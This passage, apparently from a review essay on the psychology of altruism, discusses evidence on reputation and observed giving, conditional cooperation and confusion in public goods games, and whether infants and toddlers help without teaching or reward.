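Several attempts to repeat the effect on generosity failed, and in 2017 two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues found no overall evidence that pictures of eyes make people more generous. The early studies may have found an effect by chance, and researchers who found none may have been less likely to publish. Pictures of eyes may still discourage people from breaking rules, as a later meta-analysis by Keith Dear and colleagues suggested for antisocial behaviour, and paying for a drink is closer to obeying a rule than to giving a present.

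People may still respond automatically to clearer signs of an audience, such as footsteps or a voice in the next room, but research on pictures of eyes no longer gives much reason to think so.

### Gambling with a partner's money

Most of these studies measure giving, but Arfer and colleagues examined whether concern for reputation keeps people from harming others. Students repeatedly chose between a sure gain of $15 and a gamble, such as a 70% chance of winning $40 and a 30% chance of losing $40. In some gambles, a partner would bear half of any loss. The money was imaginary, but students believed that their total would determine whether they received a real $5 and their gambles could also affect their partner's chance of receiving $5.

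In the first experiment, some students believed that their partner would see a list of their choices and then have a chance to discuss them. Others believed that their choices would remain secret. The secret group accepted 41% of gambles with shared losses and 28% of ordinary ones, so they took more risks when someone else would bear part of the loss. Students who expected their partner to see the list accepted 35% of shared gambles and 36% of ordinary ones. Arfer and colleagues concluded that concern for reputation had kept these students from taking extra risks when losses were shared.

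Each group had only 17 students, and part of the contrast comes from students who expected to be seen accepting more of the ordinary gambles, which could not hurt their partner. It is also hard to separate concern for reputation from dread of talking face to face with someone whose money they had lost.

The second experiment was a better test of altruism. Students first got to know a partner by asking each other increasingly personal questions. They then chose whether to accept gambles whose losses the partner would share. For some gambles, the partner would know the student was responsible, and for others, an unseen third person would get the blame. A student who cared only about her partner's losses would avoid both kinds equally. Students accepted 41% of the open gambles and 48% of those blamed on someone else, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

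But Arfer and colleagues' title goes further than this result. They also included gambles in which the student's own possible loss was halved and nobody bore the other half. Students accepted 42% of these, almost the same as when their partner openly bore the other half. So they hardly seemed to hold back for their partner's sake, even when their partner would know. They did find gambles slightly more attractive when they could hurt their partner and blame someone else. Arfer and colleagues suggest that some students may have seen this as a special opportunity. The experiment shows that blame influences people, but it involved only 32 students after exclusions, and very small harms to someone they had met a few minutes earlier.

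### Why people hide their generosity

Many people give anonymously, which is strange if being seen to give improves a person's reputation. The review *No good deed goes unpunished* cites research that found people are especially likely to give anonymously when their gift is unusually large. It also cites studies in which public recognition made people less willing to donate to charity or give blood.

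Observers judge donors' motives as well as their acts, so donors who want a good reputation have a reason to hide that they want one. People think less of donors who advertise their good deeds, benefit from them personally or carefully work out what they would give up before helping. They may also admire a generous act less when it looks like an attempt to gain admiration.

Generous people can also make others look bad. Craig Parks and Asako Stone ran public goods games in which players could vote to expel a member. Players expelled the most generous members as often as the worst free-riders, even though the generous ones put more money into the shared pool. One player explained, "He makes us all look bad." In similar games where players can pay to fine each other, some fine the most cooperative members, which researchers call antisocial punishment.

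Two findings support the idea that people punish generous players to protect their own standing. This antisocial punishment is rare among third parties, who don't look worse by comparison because they aren't playing the game. Aleta Pleasant and Pat Barclay also found that it was most common when somebody was evaluating the players as possible partners for another game. A generous player is then a rival to be chosen, and reducing her advantage may help the others.

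Recipients have their own reasons to object to help. They may see a large gift as a claim to superiority, as the Bangladeshi villagers perhaps did. People in some societies refuse generous offers in economic games for this reason. Help from a powerful group can raise the same suspicion. In one study, Israeli Arabs who imagined receiving help from Israeli Jews tended to see it as a way to preserve inequalities.

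It may therefore be more important to avoid a bad reputation than to earn an outstanding one. In their review, Raihani and Power note that people condemn someone who breaks a promise but give no extra credit to someone who does more than she promised. If other kinds of helping work this way, people who are being watched should give about as much as others expect and no more. This might explain why List's dictators gave less when they had a more selfish option, since that option lowered the standard they had to meet.

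Hidden generosity isn't necessarily unselfish either. A donor who leaves her name off a fundraising page may suspect that her friends will guess who she is and admire her modesty. Moshe Hoffman and colleagues modelled such "buried" signals, which few people notice but those who do find impressive. In their model, natural selection can favour hiding a good deed if the helper gains more from the admiration of a few observers than she loses by being unknown to the rest. Anonymous gifts are stronger evidence against a reputational motive when discovery is nearly impossible, as in Elizabeth Hoffman and Kevin McCabe's game with envelopes.

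### What observation does not explain

List puts the average gift in standard dictator games at roughly 20% of the money, and Engel puts it at 28%. In the first double-blind game, where nobody could know who had given what, the average was about 9%, or roughly a third to a half of the usual amount. About one third of people in that game gave something, compared with nearly two thirds in Engel's data. Bereczkei found a similar drop in a more ordinary kind of help, with half as many students volunteering out of sight of their classmates as in front of them.

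These estimates are rough. The dictator games being compared had different participants and procedures, and if Barmettler and colleagues are right that hiding choices from the experimenter makes little difference, people might still give more than half the usual amount when no one can know. But such giving almost disappears when people have earned the money and the stakes are high, and nobody at the Las Vegas bus stops gave anything. Observation can't explain these differences. What people think they are entitled to, and whether anyone has suggested that they share, seem to matter at least as much as being watched.

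We can't treat all of the remaining giving as altruism either. The experiments on wilful ignorance suggest that some people give partly because they want to think well of themselves. Some researchers also see anonymous giving as a habit that people acquired where their reputation was at stake. Given these explanations, the amount we can confidently attribute to concern for the recipient is less than a tenth of a typical windfall.

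But dictator games may underestimate what people would do for someone in need. The recipient is usually another student who has also received a fee for turning up, so a dictator who cares about others might reasonably see no need to give her more. Sealed envelopes reduced gifts of money to people without any particular need, but in the Janet experiments, people who felt more empathic concern offered more of their time even in private.

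## Do people cooperate only when others do?

In the dictator game, one player decides alone how much to give. But many of the good things people do, such as paying taxes or saving water in a drought, are contributions to a joint effort, where people may care what everyone else is doing.

In the public goods game described earlier, four players hold 20 coins each, and every coin put in the common pool pays 0.4 of a coin to each player. A player who gives all 20 therefore loses 12 and earns the others 8 each, whatever the others do. Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) point out in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* that a player motivated by simple altruism or warm glow should contribute the same amount however much the others contribute. A selfish player should always contribute nothing.

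### A contribution for every case

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) tested this with a game played in groups of four. Each player first chooses how much to contribute. She then fills in a table showing what she would give if the others gave an average of 0 coins, 1 coin, and so on up to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group contributes the amount her table lists for the average of the other three's first choices, while those three contribute what they first chose. Either choice could count, so everyone has a reason to take both seriously. The game is played only once, so nobody can use her table to encourage the others to give more.

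Half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, and a third were free-riders, who gave nothing whatever the others gave. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) combined 17 later studies that used this method, with over 7,000 individual observations. They found that conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and free-riding was frequent, but very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did, as a simple altruist would.

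One explanation is that people dislike unequal outcomes, as Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. Suppose being one coin ahead of the others bothers a player as much as losing β coins would. Each coin she contributes costs her 0.6 of a coin and reduces her lead by 1, so she will match the others' contributions if β is greater than 0.6. She will not give more than they do, because she would lose money and also fall behind. Other conditional cooperators may want to repay kindness or do what everyone else does.

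### Why contributions fall

When people play the game repeatedly, they typically start by contributing about half of their coins and then give less and less. Conditional cooperation could explain this. For example, a group might have three players who always give the average of what the others gave in the previous round, and a fourth who never gives. If the three each give 10 coins in the first round, each sees the others give an average of 6.7 (two 10s and a 0) and gives that in the second round. They each give 4.4 in the third round and 3 in the fourth.

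Contributions can fall even without a free-rider, because many conditional cooperators give slightly less than others do. If everyone gives 10% less than the group's average in the previous round, an initial contribution of 10 coins shrinks to less than 4 by the tenth round. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) describes a 2010 study in which Fischbacher and Gächter asked participants to fill in the table and to predict what others would give. Together, the two answers predicted participants' actual contributions fairly well.

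Selfish players may also contribute for a while if they expect others to respond. Suppose a selfish player in a group with three perfect matchers gives 20 coins once, at a loss of 12. The average contribution that each matcher sees rises by 6.7 coins, so together they give 20 more in the next round, and she gets 8 of them back. In the round after that, they give 13.3 more than they did originally, which returns another 5.3 to her. She has then made a small profit, so giving is worthwhile if at least two more rounds remain, but she should stop as the end approaches. This strategy could account for some contributions in repeated games, but not in one-off games.

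### Cooperating with computers

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, suggested that confusion may explain some of the cooperation seen in these games. They had people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution, and found the same types of player as in games between people. Players who misunderstood how to earn the most money tended to cooperate more, and the usual control questions did not guarantee that people understood the game.

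In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022), 76% of the 845 participants were conditional cooperators when playing with people, and 69% were when playing with computers. Only 7% behaved as we would expect fair-minded people who understand the game to behave, cooperating conditionally with people and keeping everything when playing with computers. Another 65% were conditional cooperators with both.

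More than 7% may care about fairness, because someone may match a computer's contribution out of confusion and a person's out of fairness. She may also match computers because she is in the habit of matching others, or because she suspects that somebody collects the computers' earnings. But the results are a serious problem for using the table to measure fairness, because people's responses are nearly the same with computers, where fairness should play no part.

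The instructions may cause some of the confusion. Katuščák and Miklánek list several reasons given by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West. The original instructions called a contribution an "investment", which may suggest a risky venture that succeeds only if others join in. Only one of the four control questions illustrated the conflict between a player's own interest and the group's. Participants who have to enter a contribution for every possible average may also reasonably conclude that their answers are supposed to vary.

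### Do people learn about others or about the game?

If many players are confused, contributions may fall because the players gradually learn that giving loses them money. This is usually hard to distinguish from disappointment with others, since players see both what the others gave and what they earned. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, therefore separated the two kinds of information. Their 616 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with the same payoffs as in the example above.

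Groups that saw only their own earnings cut their contributions from 49% of their coins to 18%. Groups that saw only the others' contributions cut theirs from 47% to 29%. In groups that saw both, contributions fell by an extra 1.5 percentage points per round compared with groups that saw only contributions. Seeing earnings as well should have made no difference to players who understood the rules, because they could calculate their earnings from the contributions. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from data on 237 published games.

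The evidence against disappointment as an explanation is weaker. Contributions did not fall reliably faster in groups that saw what others gave than in groups that saw nothing. But only 21 groups saw nothing, and the results are compatible with a difference of up to about 2 percentage points per round, which would be as large as the effect of earnings.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also tested directly whether participants understood the game. Before the main game, participants played one round with computers, knowing that no other person would gain from their contributions. 82% still contributed something, and the average contribution was 8.2 of their 20 coins. At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a one-off game depends on what others give. Only 25% correctly answered that it does not.

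However, answers to this question were less closely related to behaviour than the confusion hypothesis would suggest. Of the 153 people who answered correctly, 105 had given coins to the computers before the main game, and 75 did so again afterwards. Either a correct answer is poor evidence of understanding, or some people who understand the game have other reasons to give to a computer.

When the researchers asked participants about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and another 6% had wanted to make more than other people. But 28% said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% had wanted the group to earn as much as possible even if they earned less themselves. If these answers are accurate, a large minority of players were not selfish. However, people may have described their motives inaccurately, especially after several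 rounds in which contributions fell.

Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral also found evidence against the view that people's attitudes stay the same and they merely learn what others are like. They had 134 students in Trento play ten rounds of a two-player game, each with a randomly chosen partner. In every round, the students stated how they would respond to each choice their partner might make. Someone with a settled wish to match others would have no reason to change these answers after meeting selfish partners, because the answers already cover selfish choices.

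Many students changed their strategies. Of the 54 who began as perfect matchers, only 16 were still mostly choosing that strategy in the last five rounds. Of the 35 who began by always keeping everything, 27 were still mostly doing so. The students may still have been learning the game, although all of them had passed a comprehension test and practised against computers. Or people may feel less obliged to be fair after others have treated them unfairly. Showing students more about their partners' strategies made no significant difference, which counts somewhat against this second explanation.

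### Explaining the game more carefully

If confusion produces conditional cooperation, a better explanation of the game should reduce it. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) gave 93 students in Munich either the usual instructions or the same instructions with an extra paragraph. Students who got the extra paragraph read that they would earn the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did, and that the group would earn the most if everybody contributed everything. They also read a warning that if they gave more than the others, the others would end up with more money.

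Of the students who read this paragraph, 67% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of those who did not. Their cooperation is hard to attribute to ignorance of how to make money, since the instructions had just told them. However, they answered control questions no better than the other students, so the paragraph may have taught them little. It may also have reduced how much they gave. In the repeated game, they contributed an average of 7.5 of their 20 coins, compared with 9.1 in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 3.4 coins, which is more than a third of the other group's average.

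Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required participants to pass a longer quiz before continuing. They then asked how much a participant should contribute to maximise her own benefit in a one-off game if the others had contributed 30 units in total. Only 2.5% of participants in the first experiment and 4% in the second got this wrong. People contributed more when they played with humans than with computers, and the mix of types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, meaning preferences about how others fare, mattered more than confusion, and suggested that people who gave to computers might be following a social norm.

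Two letters to the journal disagreed. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that in the second experiment, 74% of participants failed the earlier comprehension question from Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West even after passing the new quiz. That question was whether the amount that maximises a player's earnings in a single round depends on what the others contribute. A person could answer the new question correctly and still get this one wrong if she believed her choice could influence what the others gave in the same round. She would see that she should give nothing when the others' total was fixed at 30, but in the actual game she might contribute in the hope that the others would follow.

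Wang and colleagues had argued that the earlier question was not directly relevant, and that people who got it wrong behaved much like those who got it right. Strømland and colleagues replied that 72 participants were too few to show that the two groups behaved alike. They cited a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% got a question like Wang's wrong despite also having passed a quiz. In that study, confusion substantially changed which types of player people appeared to be.

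In the second letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they could not show that their quiz had reduced confusion. Participants had also given a substantial amount to computers. Fosgaard and Wengström added that people can misunderstand what is best for the group as well as what is best for themselves, and that the amount of confusion depends on whether the instructions describe the choice as giving or taking. Some players may therefore contribute little because they don't realise how much the group would gain if they gave more.

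Wang and colleagues held to their position in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024), arguing in the title that confusion "should not be used to explain cooperative behavior" in these experiments. That seems too strong, given that three quarters of their own participants failed a simple question about the game. But their critics have not explained away the finding that people give more to humans than to computers, as we would expect if some players care what happens to the others.

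### Removing one motive at a time

Comparisons between humans and computers can't show which social motive people are acting on. Katuščák and Miklánek designed an experiment to separate several of these motives. Participants filled in a table like Fischbacher's four times, and each time the researchers removed one possible reason for matching. Real people received the earnings in every version.

| Participants responded to | How the other members' contributions were set | Motives that could still matter |
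|---|---|---|
| The other members' average contribution | The members chose them | Reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion, confusion |
| The other members' average contribution | Copied from people outside the group | Conformity, inequality aversion, confusion |
| The other members' average contribution | A computer picked them at random | Inequality aversion, confusion |
| The average of three unrelated random numbers | A computer picked them at random | Confusion |

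When outsiders' choices set the contributions, a participant has no kindness to repay, but she can still follow what other people did. In the last version, the number she responds to is unrelated to anyone's behaviour or earnings. People who still give more when the number is higher may misunderstand the game, or they may be "anchoring" (letting an irrelevant number influence their decision).

Participants responded strongly even to the irrelevant numbers. Katuščák and Miklánek estimated that confusion and anchoring accounted for about two thirds of conditional cooperation, inequality aversion for a quarter, conformity for a tenth, and reciprocity for almost nothing. Participants who see all the versions in a row may not notice what has changed, so they also gave the first and last versions to separate groups. In that comparison, confusion and anchoring accounted for 59% of conditional cooperation,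 or 45% among people who showed that they understood the instructions well.

These percentages describe how much people's contributions vary with those of others, not how much people give in total. They also assume that the effects of the different motives simply add together. In an earlier experiment, Nicholas Bardsley and Rupert Sausgruber attributed two thirds of the combined effect of reciprocity and conformity to reciprocity, so the near absence of reciprocity here may depend on the experiment's design. The evidence that confusion matters is more consistent, since people in the other experiments also adjusted their contributions to those of computers.

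### When giving does more good

People who care about others should give more when giving does more good and costs them less. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, tested this in two studies with 2,232 participants in total. In the simpler study, groups of four played once, and each player had 100 units to keep or put in a shared pool. For every unit in the pool, each member received 0.4 of a unit in some groups and 0.8 in others. At the lower rate, a player who gives everything loses 60 units and brings the other three 40 each. At the higher rate, she loses only 20 and brings them 80 each.

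Doubling the return made no significant difference to contributions. They were 0.7 percentage points lower on average at the higher rate, and the study was large enough to suggest that a true increase of 8 points or more is unlikely. In another version, the researchers also halved the starting amount, to keep the greatest possible gain from cooperation the same. Contributions were then 4.7 points higher, but this could have been due to chance. People gave about 40–50% of what they had in every version, so a general unwillingness to cooperate does not explain the result. The second study, in which contributions also benefited people who could not contribute, found no effect of the higher return either.

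This doesn't fit well with most of the explanations above. An altruist should be more willing to give when the return is higher. A player who dislikes inequality should match others if β is greater than 0.2, instead of 0.6, so more people should match. Even a confused player who sees her contribution as an investment should find the higher return attractive.

The results fit better with a rule of thumb, such as giving about half or giving what they expect others to give. Participants did not expect others to give more at the higher rate, so people who match others would have had no reason to give more themselves. Each participant also saw only one rate and may not have known whether it was generous. In earlier experiments, where people played repeatedly or considered several rates, they contributed more when the return was higher. People also respond to the benefits of cooperation in one-off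 prisoner's dilemmas, so the finding may not apply to simpler choices.

### How much is fairness?

According to *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, early economic experiments mainly tested hypotheses about markets, and researchers became interested in measuring preferences such as fairness and trust only later. These preferences are particularly hard to measure with the public goods game, because people can contribute the same amount out of fairness, habit or strategy, or by mistake.

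If Katuščák and Miklánek's estimates are roughly right, about half of conditional cooperation in the standard one-off game comes from misunderstanding or from the way the experiment presents the numbers. Most of the rest seems to come from a dislike of unequal outcomes, and a smaller part from following others. Strategy plays no part in a one-off game if players understand the game. How much strategy contributes in repeated games is unknown, but it could be considerable in the early rounds.

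The proportions may be very different outside the laboratory, so it would be a mistake to conclude that half of everyday cooperation is due to confusion. People usually understand a rota for cleaning a shared staircase much better than they understand a marginal return of 0.4. They also know their neighbours, which gives them more reason to act strategically and to care about fairness.

### Can a conditional motive be a moral one?

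A tenant who cleans the staircase when her turn comes, but stops after all her neighbours have stopped, isn't necessarily selfish. She may think that everyone who uses the stairs should share the work, and that she has no duty to do it all herself. We learn more about her motive when the others are doing their share and she could skip her turn unnoticed. If she still cleans then, she is probably not just trying to keep the others cooperating.

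The last row of Fischbacher's table presents the same choice. The others have each given all 20 of their coins, and a player who matches them loses 12 coins that nobody will repay. If she understands this and still writes 20, she is acting against her financial interest, and fairness is a natural explanation. The first row is much weaker evidence of fairness, because someone who gives nothing when others give nothing may care about fairness or may only want to avoid losing out.

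People who want to do their fair share are aiming at a fair arrangement, not another person's welfare, so their motive isn't psychological altruism. It is closer to what Batson calls principlism. Following a norm can also be a moral motive if a person thinks the norm is right, but this is less obvious if she would copy whatever her neighbours did. The tendency to give slightly less than others suggests that many people's sense of fairness competes with their self-interest.

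People can also make their help depend on what others do when they shouldn't. If a child is drowning, a bystander isn't excused from helping because the others do nothing. The duty to share a burden may depend on what others do, but the child needs help either way. Some people seem to feel this difference, since Batson's more empathic participants helped about as readily when they had an excuse not to, such as hearing that most others had refused.

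## Do young children and other apes help without teaching or reward?

One-year-olds have had far less time than adults to learn what their society expects of them, and nobody has taught chimpanzees about duty or fairness. If toddlers and chimpanzees help anyway, teaching can't be the only source of helpfulness.

Researchers have studied three behaviours that are easy to confuse. Infants may prefer characters who help others. Toddlers may help someone when it requires almost no sacrifice, for example by handing back a dropped peg. Children may also share food or stickers that they would like to keep. Each behaviour needs its own evidence, because an infant could prefer helpers without wanting to help.

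### Infants and the hill

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged 6 and 10 months a climber that tried and failed to get up a steep hill. A helper pushed the climber up, and a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, most infants reached for the helper. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that the ability to judge others by how they treat third parties is innate.

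*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers a simpler explanation. Infants may have liked the helper because they associated it with the climber's bouncing at the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this by comparing the effects of the bouncing and a social cue, the climber's gaze towards its goal. She reported that the gaze explained the infants' choices, which suggests they understood what the climber was trying to do.

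Other laboratories have had trouble repeating the original result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) followed detailed advice from Hamlin when testing 32 infants, and exactly half reached for the helper. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, then made a much larger attempt in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 in the analysis. Of the infants who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Of those who instead saw the characters push an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, or from the other.

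Lucca and colleagues take this as evidence against a preference for helpers in the hill experiment. They suggest that the preference is weaker than earlier studies indicated, develops later or does not exist. Judging by the percentages, about 300 infants saw the climber, so probably not much more than 55% of infants would choose the helper under these conditions.

However, the hill may be a poor test. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants looked more at helpers in a different scene, involving a ball. The paper notes that earlier studies had found larger effects with the ball scene than with the hill, and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching because each infant reaches only once.

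Infants may also interpret the show differently than Hamlin first supposed. According to *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, they treat helping as a sign that the helper cares about the particular character it helped. If so, an infant who watches one stranger help another has no special reason to expect the helper to be kind to her, and may not prefer the helper even if she understood the show.

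### Newborns

Even the youngest infants in these studies had several months of experience. Geraci, Surian and colleagues therefore tested 5-day-olds at a hospital in Catania (*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, 2025). The newborns saw two animations side by side. In both, a ball twice moved up a slope and fell back. A second ball then pushed it to the top in one animation and to the bottom in the other.

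The 18 newborns who saw these animations looked at the helping for an average of 45.6 seconds and at the hindering for 30.1 seconds. Fourteen of them looked longer at the helping. Another 18 saw control versions in which the pushed ball never moved by itself, and they did not reliably look longer at either side. When the team repeated the main experiment with 18 more newborns, 14 again looked longer at the helping. The team could not repeat the control because Geraci was moving to another university and lost access to newborns.

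The samples were small, and in the first helping experiment the whole difference came from the first of two one-minute trials. Longer looking doesn't necessarily show approval, since people also stare at accidents. Geraci and colleagues accept that the newborns may have responded to how closely the balls' actions matched, without judging either ball to be good. The control doesn't rule this out, because a ball that never tries to climb gives the other ball nothing to match. The study is evidence that newborns can tell these events apart, but not that they want anyone to get help.

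### Toddlers who hand things back

The evidence that toddlers help is much stronger. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* describes experiments that Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published in 2006. Eighteen-month-olds watched an adult drop objects that rolled out of reach, or struggle with a physical obstacle. Most children helped with at least one task, although nobody praised or rewarded them. Warneken and Tomasello later found similar behaviour in 14-month-olds. In other experiments, toddlers kept helping when they had to leave an interesting toy or climb over obstacles to do it.

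Toddlers seem to help whether or not anyone is watching or encouraging them, and whether or not the person they help thanks them, according to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016). Children just over two will also solve a problem for an adult who is facing away and hasn't noticed it. In *The roots of human altruism* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello argue that infants are "naturally altruistic", very probably without concern for reputation or repayment, and that social experience later shapes this tendency.

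But a toddler may hand over a peg because she wants to join in, or because she likes to see an action completed. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* gave children a choice between helping someone who needed it and someone who did not. Children aged 3½ favoured the person in need, but those aged 1½ did not. The younger children looked at both people on nearly every trial, so inattention cannot explain their lack of preference.

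Toddlers' behaviour at home also suggests that they like to join in. Hammond and Brownell (2018), in *Happily Unhelpful*, surveyed more than 500 American families with children aged one to four about nine common chores. Most parents said that their children's help was sometimes unhelpful, and they attributed it to various motives. Unhelpful help is easier to understand if much of the appeal is in taking part, but it doesn't show that children are indifferent to their parents' needs. A child who spreads the washing across the floor may believe she is being useful.

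### Rewards and praise

Toddlers do not seem to help only to get rewards. In *Extrinsic rewards undermine altruistic tendencies in 20-month-olds* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2008), some infants received a material reward for helping during a first phase, while others received praise or nothing. In a later phase, those who had received material rewards were less likely to help than the others. If rewards were their only motive, rewarding them should have made them help more.

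Warneken and Tomasello interpret this as an "overjustification effect". A child who enjoys helping gets a reward for it, comes to see the reward as her reason for helping, and loses interest when there is no reward. This would only happen if she already had another reason to help. Disappointment could also explain the result, since a child used to getting a toy each time may sulk when the toys stop. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) reports that material rewards also reduce later sharing.

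The timing of the reward seems to matter. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* contrasts these results with an earlier study in which more four- and five-year-olds helped when an experimenter promised them a reward. The promise gave the children an extra reason to help at the time, whereas Warneken and Tomasello looked at helping afterwards. The two findings are compatible, and neither suggests that rewards created the original wish to help.

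Praise is harder to rule out as a source of this wish. The infants in the praise group helped more than those given material rewards, and by 20 months most children have heard plenty of praise at home. Audun Dahl has argued that parents encourage infants to help and thank them for it long before the infants take part in an experiment. According to *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, one-year-olds' pleasure in helping draws on earlier good experiences with other people. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* describes evidence that toddlers whose caregivers encourage and praise helping early in the second year tend to help more, both then and later.

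This evidence is partly correlational, and parents may praise more because their children help more. But Dahl and his colleagues reported in 2017 that an experimenter's encouragement and praise made the youngest infants more helpful, including on later tasks without any praise. They found no such effect on slightly older infants. So teaching can apparently make children help earlier, although they might eventually help without it. Experiments can withhold praise only briefly, because raising a child without it would be unethical. Since nearly every child has had some encouragement or praise, the evidence doesn't show that helping is innate in the sense defined at the start.

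### What children's pupils reveal

To find out what toddlers want when they help, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello measured the children's pupils, which widen when people are aroused. *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* describes their finding that 25-month-olds' pupils were larger when an adult who needed help got none than when the child or somebody else helped.

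The toddlers seemed to relax once the adult had received help, whoever provided it. They behaved as if their aim was to see the adult helped rather than to get credit for helping.

Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, question whether children's pupils widen from concern for the other person or from interest in interacting with people. Pupils also widen for many reasons, including surprise. In another experiment, children's pupils widened when an adult fetched the wrong object for someone in need, but not when an object flew to a person on its own. A flying object should also be surprising, so surprise alone cannot explain the results.

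Even if the adult's problem upset the toddlers, they might have wanted to relieve their own discomfort, and seeing somebody else help would have done that too. Batson separated this motive from concern for the other person by letting adults leave, but the pupil experiments did not do this. The pupil experiments therefore count more against a wish for credit than against a wish for relief, which was the motive Hobbes gave for his alms.

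### Sharing at a cost

In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020) tested whether infants would give up something they valued, which picking up a peg does not require. Children aged 19 months repeatedly handed appealing food to a stranger without a spoken request. The team also tested infants who were likely to be hungry, which made the sacrifice larger.

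Toddlers may enjoy giving. In *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves*, 134 children aged about 16 to 24 months received eight treats. At different points, an experimenter asked them to give a puppet monkey one of their own treats, to give it a treat that the experimenter provided, and to give a treat to themselves. They appeared happier when they gave to the monkey than when they gave to themselves. If they had only enjoyed following instructions, they should have been just as happy when asked to treat themselves. But the experimenter prompted the gifts, so the study is better evidence of how giving feels than of how often toddlers would give unasked.

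Older children can be less generous than these studies might suggest. *Being honest won't pay* describes an experiment in which five-year-olds divided stickers with an anonymous child and consistently kept more for themselves. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports another in which five-year-olds did not reliably choose the option that also rewarded someone else. Seven-year-olds did, but only if they received the better reward themselves. As children grow up, their sharing also starts to differ between societies. These findings suggest that early helping, such as handing back a peg, doesn't simply develop into a willingness to give things away.

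### When children start to care how they look

Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave five-year-olds opportunities to share and to steal. The children shared more and stole less when another child was watching than when they were alone. Chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not a groupmate was watching.

In a related study published the same year, Kristin Leimgruber and colleagues let five-year-olds give stickers to another child. The five-year-olds were reliably generous only when the recipient could see both them and the gift. They were apparently responding to what the recipient would know, not just to another person's presence.

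School-age children also learn to appear fair when they are not. In 2014, Alex Shaw and colleagues reported that most young schoolchildren treated others fairly when an experimenter would know what they had chosen, but fewer did so when they could favour themselves and still appear fair to the experimenter. These children resemble the adults who stopped choosing fairly once they could avoid finding out how their choices affected the other player, although the adults were perhaps deceiving themselves rather than someone else.

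Other evidence fits this timing. The five-year-olds who kept most of their stickers later told another child that they had given away more than they had. *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* also mentions earlier work showing that children of this age cheat less after hearing that they have a good reputation to maintain, even if nobody is watching. By age eight, children give more when a gift affects their chances of being picked for a later game, as partner choice theory predicts.

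Children may begin to care about their reputation as early as age three. *Early Reputation Management* reports that three-year-olds were more generous after seeing pictures of eyes. However, research on adults gives little reason to trust that such pictures increase generosity, so the evidence that this concern begins at five is much better than the evidence that it begins at three.

### What twins can show

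Twin studies ask why some children are more helpful than others. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in helpfulness, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. The simplest estimate of heritability is:

h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

Here h², or heritability, is the share of the variation within a population due to genetic differences, r₁ is the correlation between identical twins, and r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins. Suppose parents' ratings of their twins' helpfulness correlate at 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4. The twins' shared home accounts for another 0.2, the rest of the correlation between identical twins. The remaining 0.4 comes from experiences the twins do not share and from errors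 in the ratings.

Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin reported in 2006 that as children grew older during early childhood, genes explained more of the variation in their prosocial behaviour and the home environment shared by siblings explained less. Parents may still matter, because the method only detects what makes children differ from one another. If every family in the sample praised helping, praise could be essential to the development of helping and still explain none of the variation.

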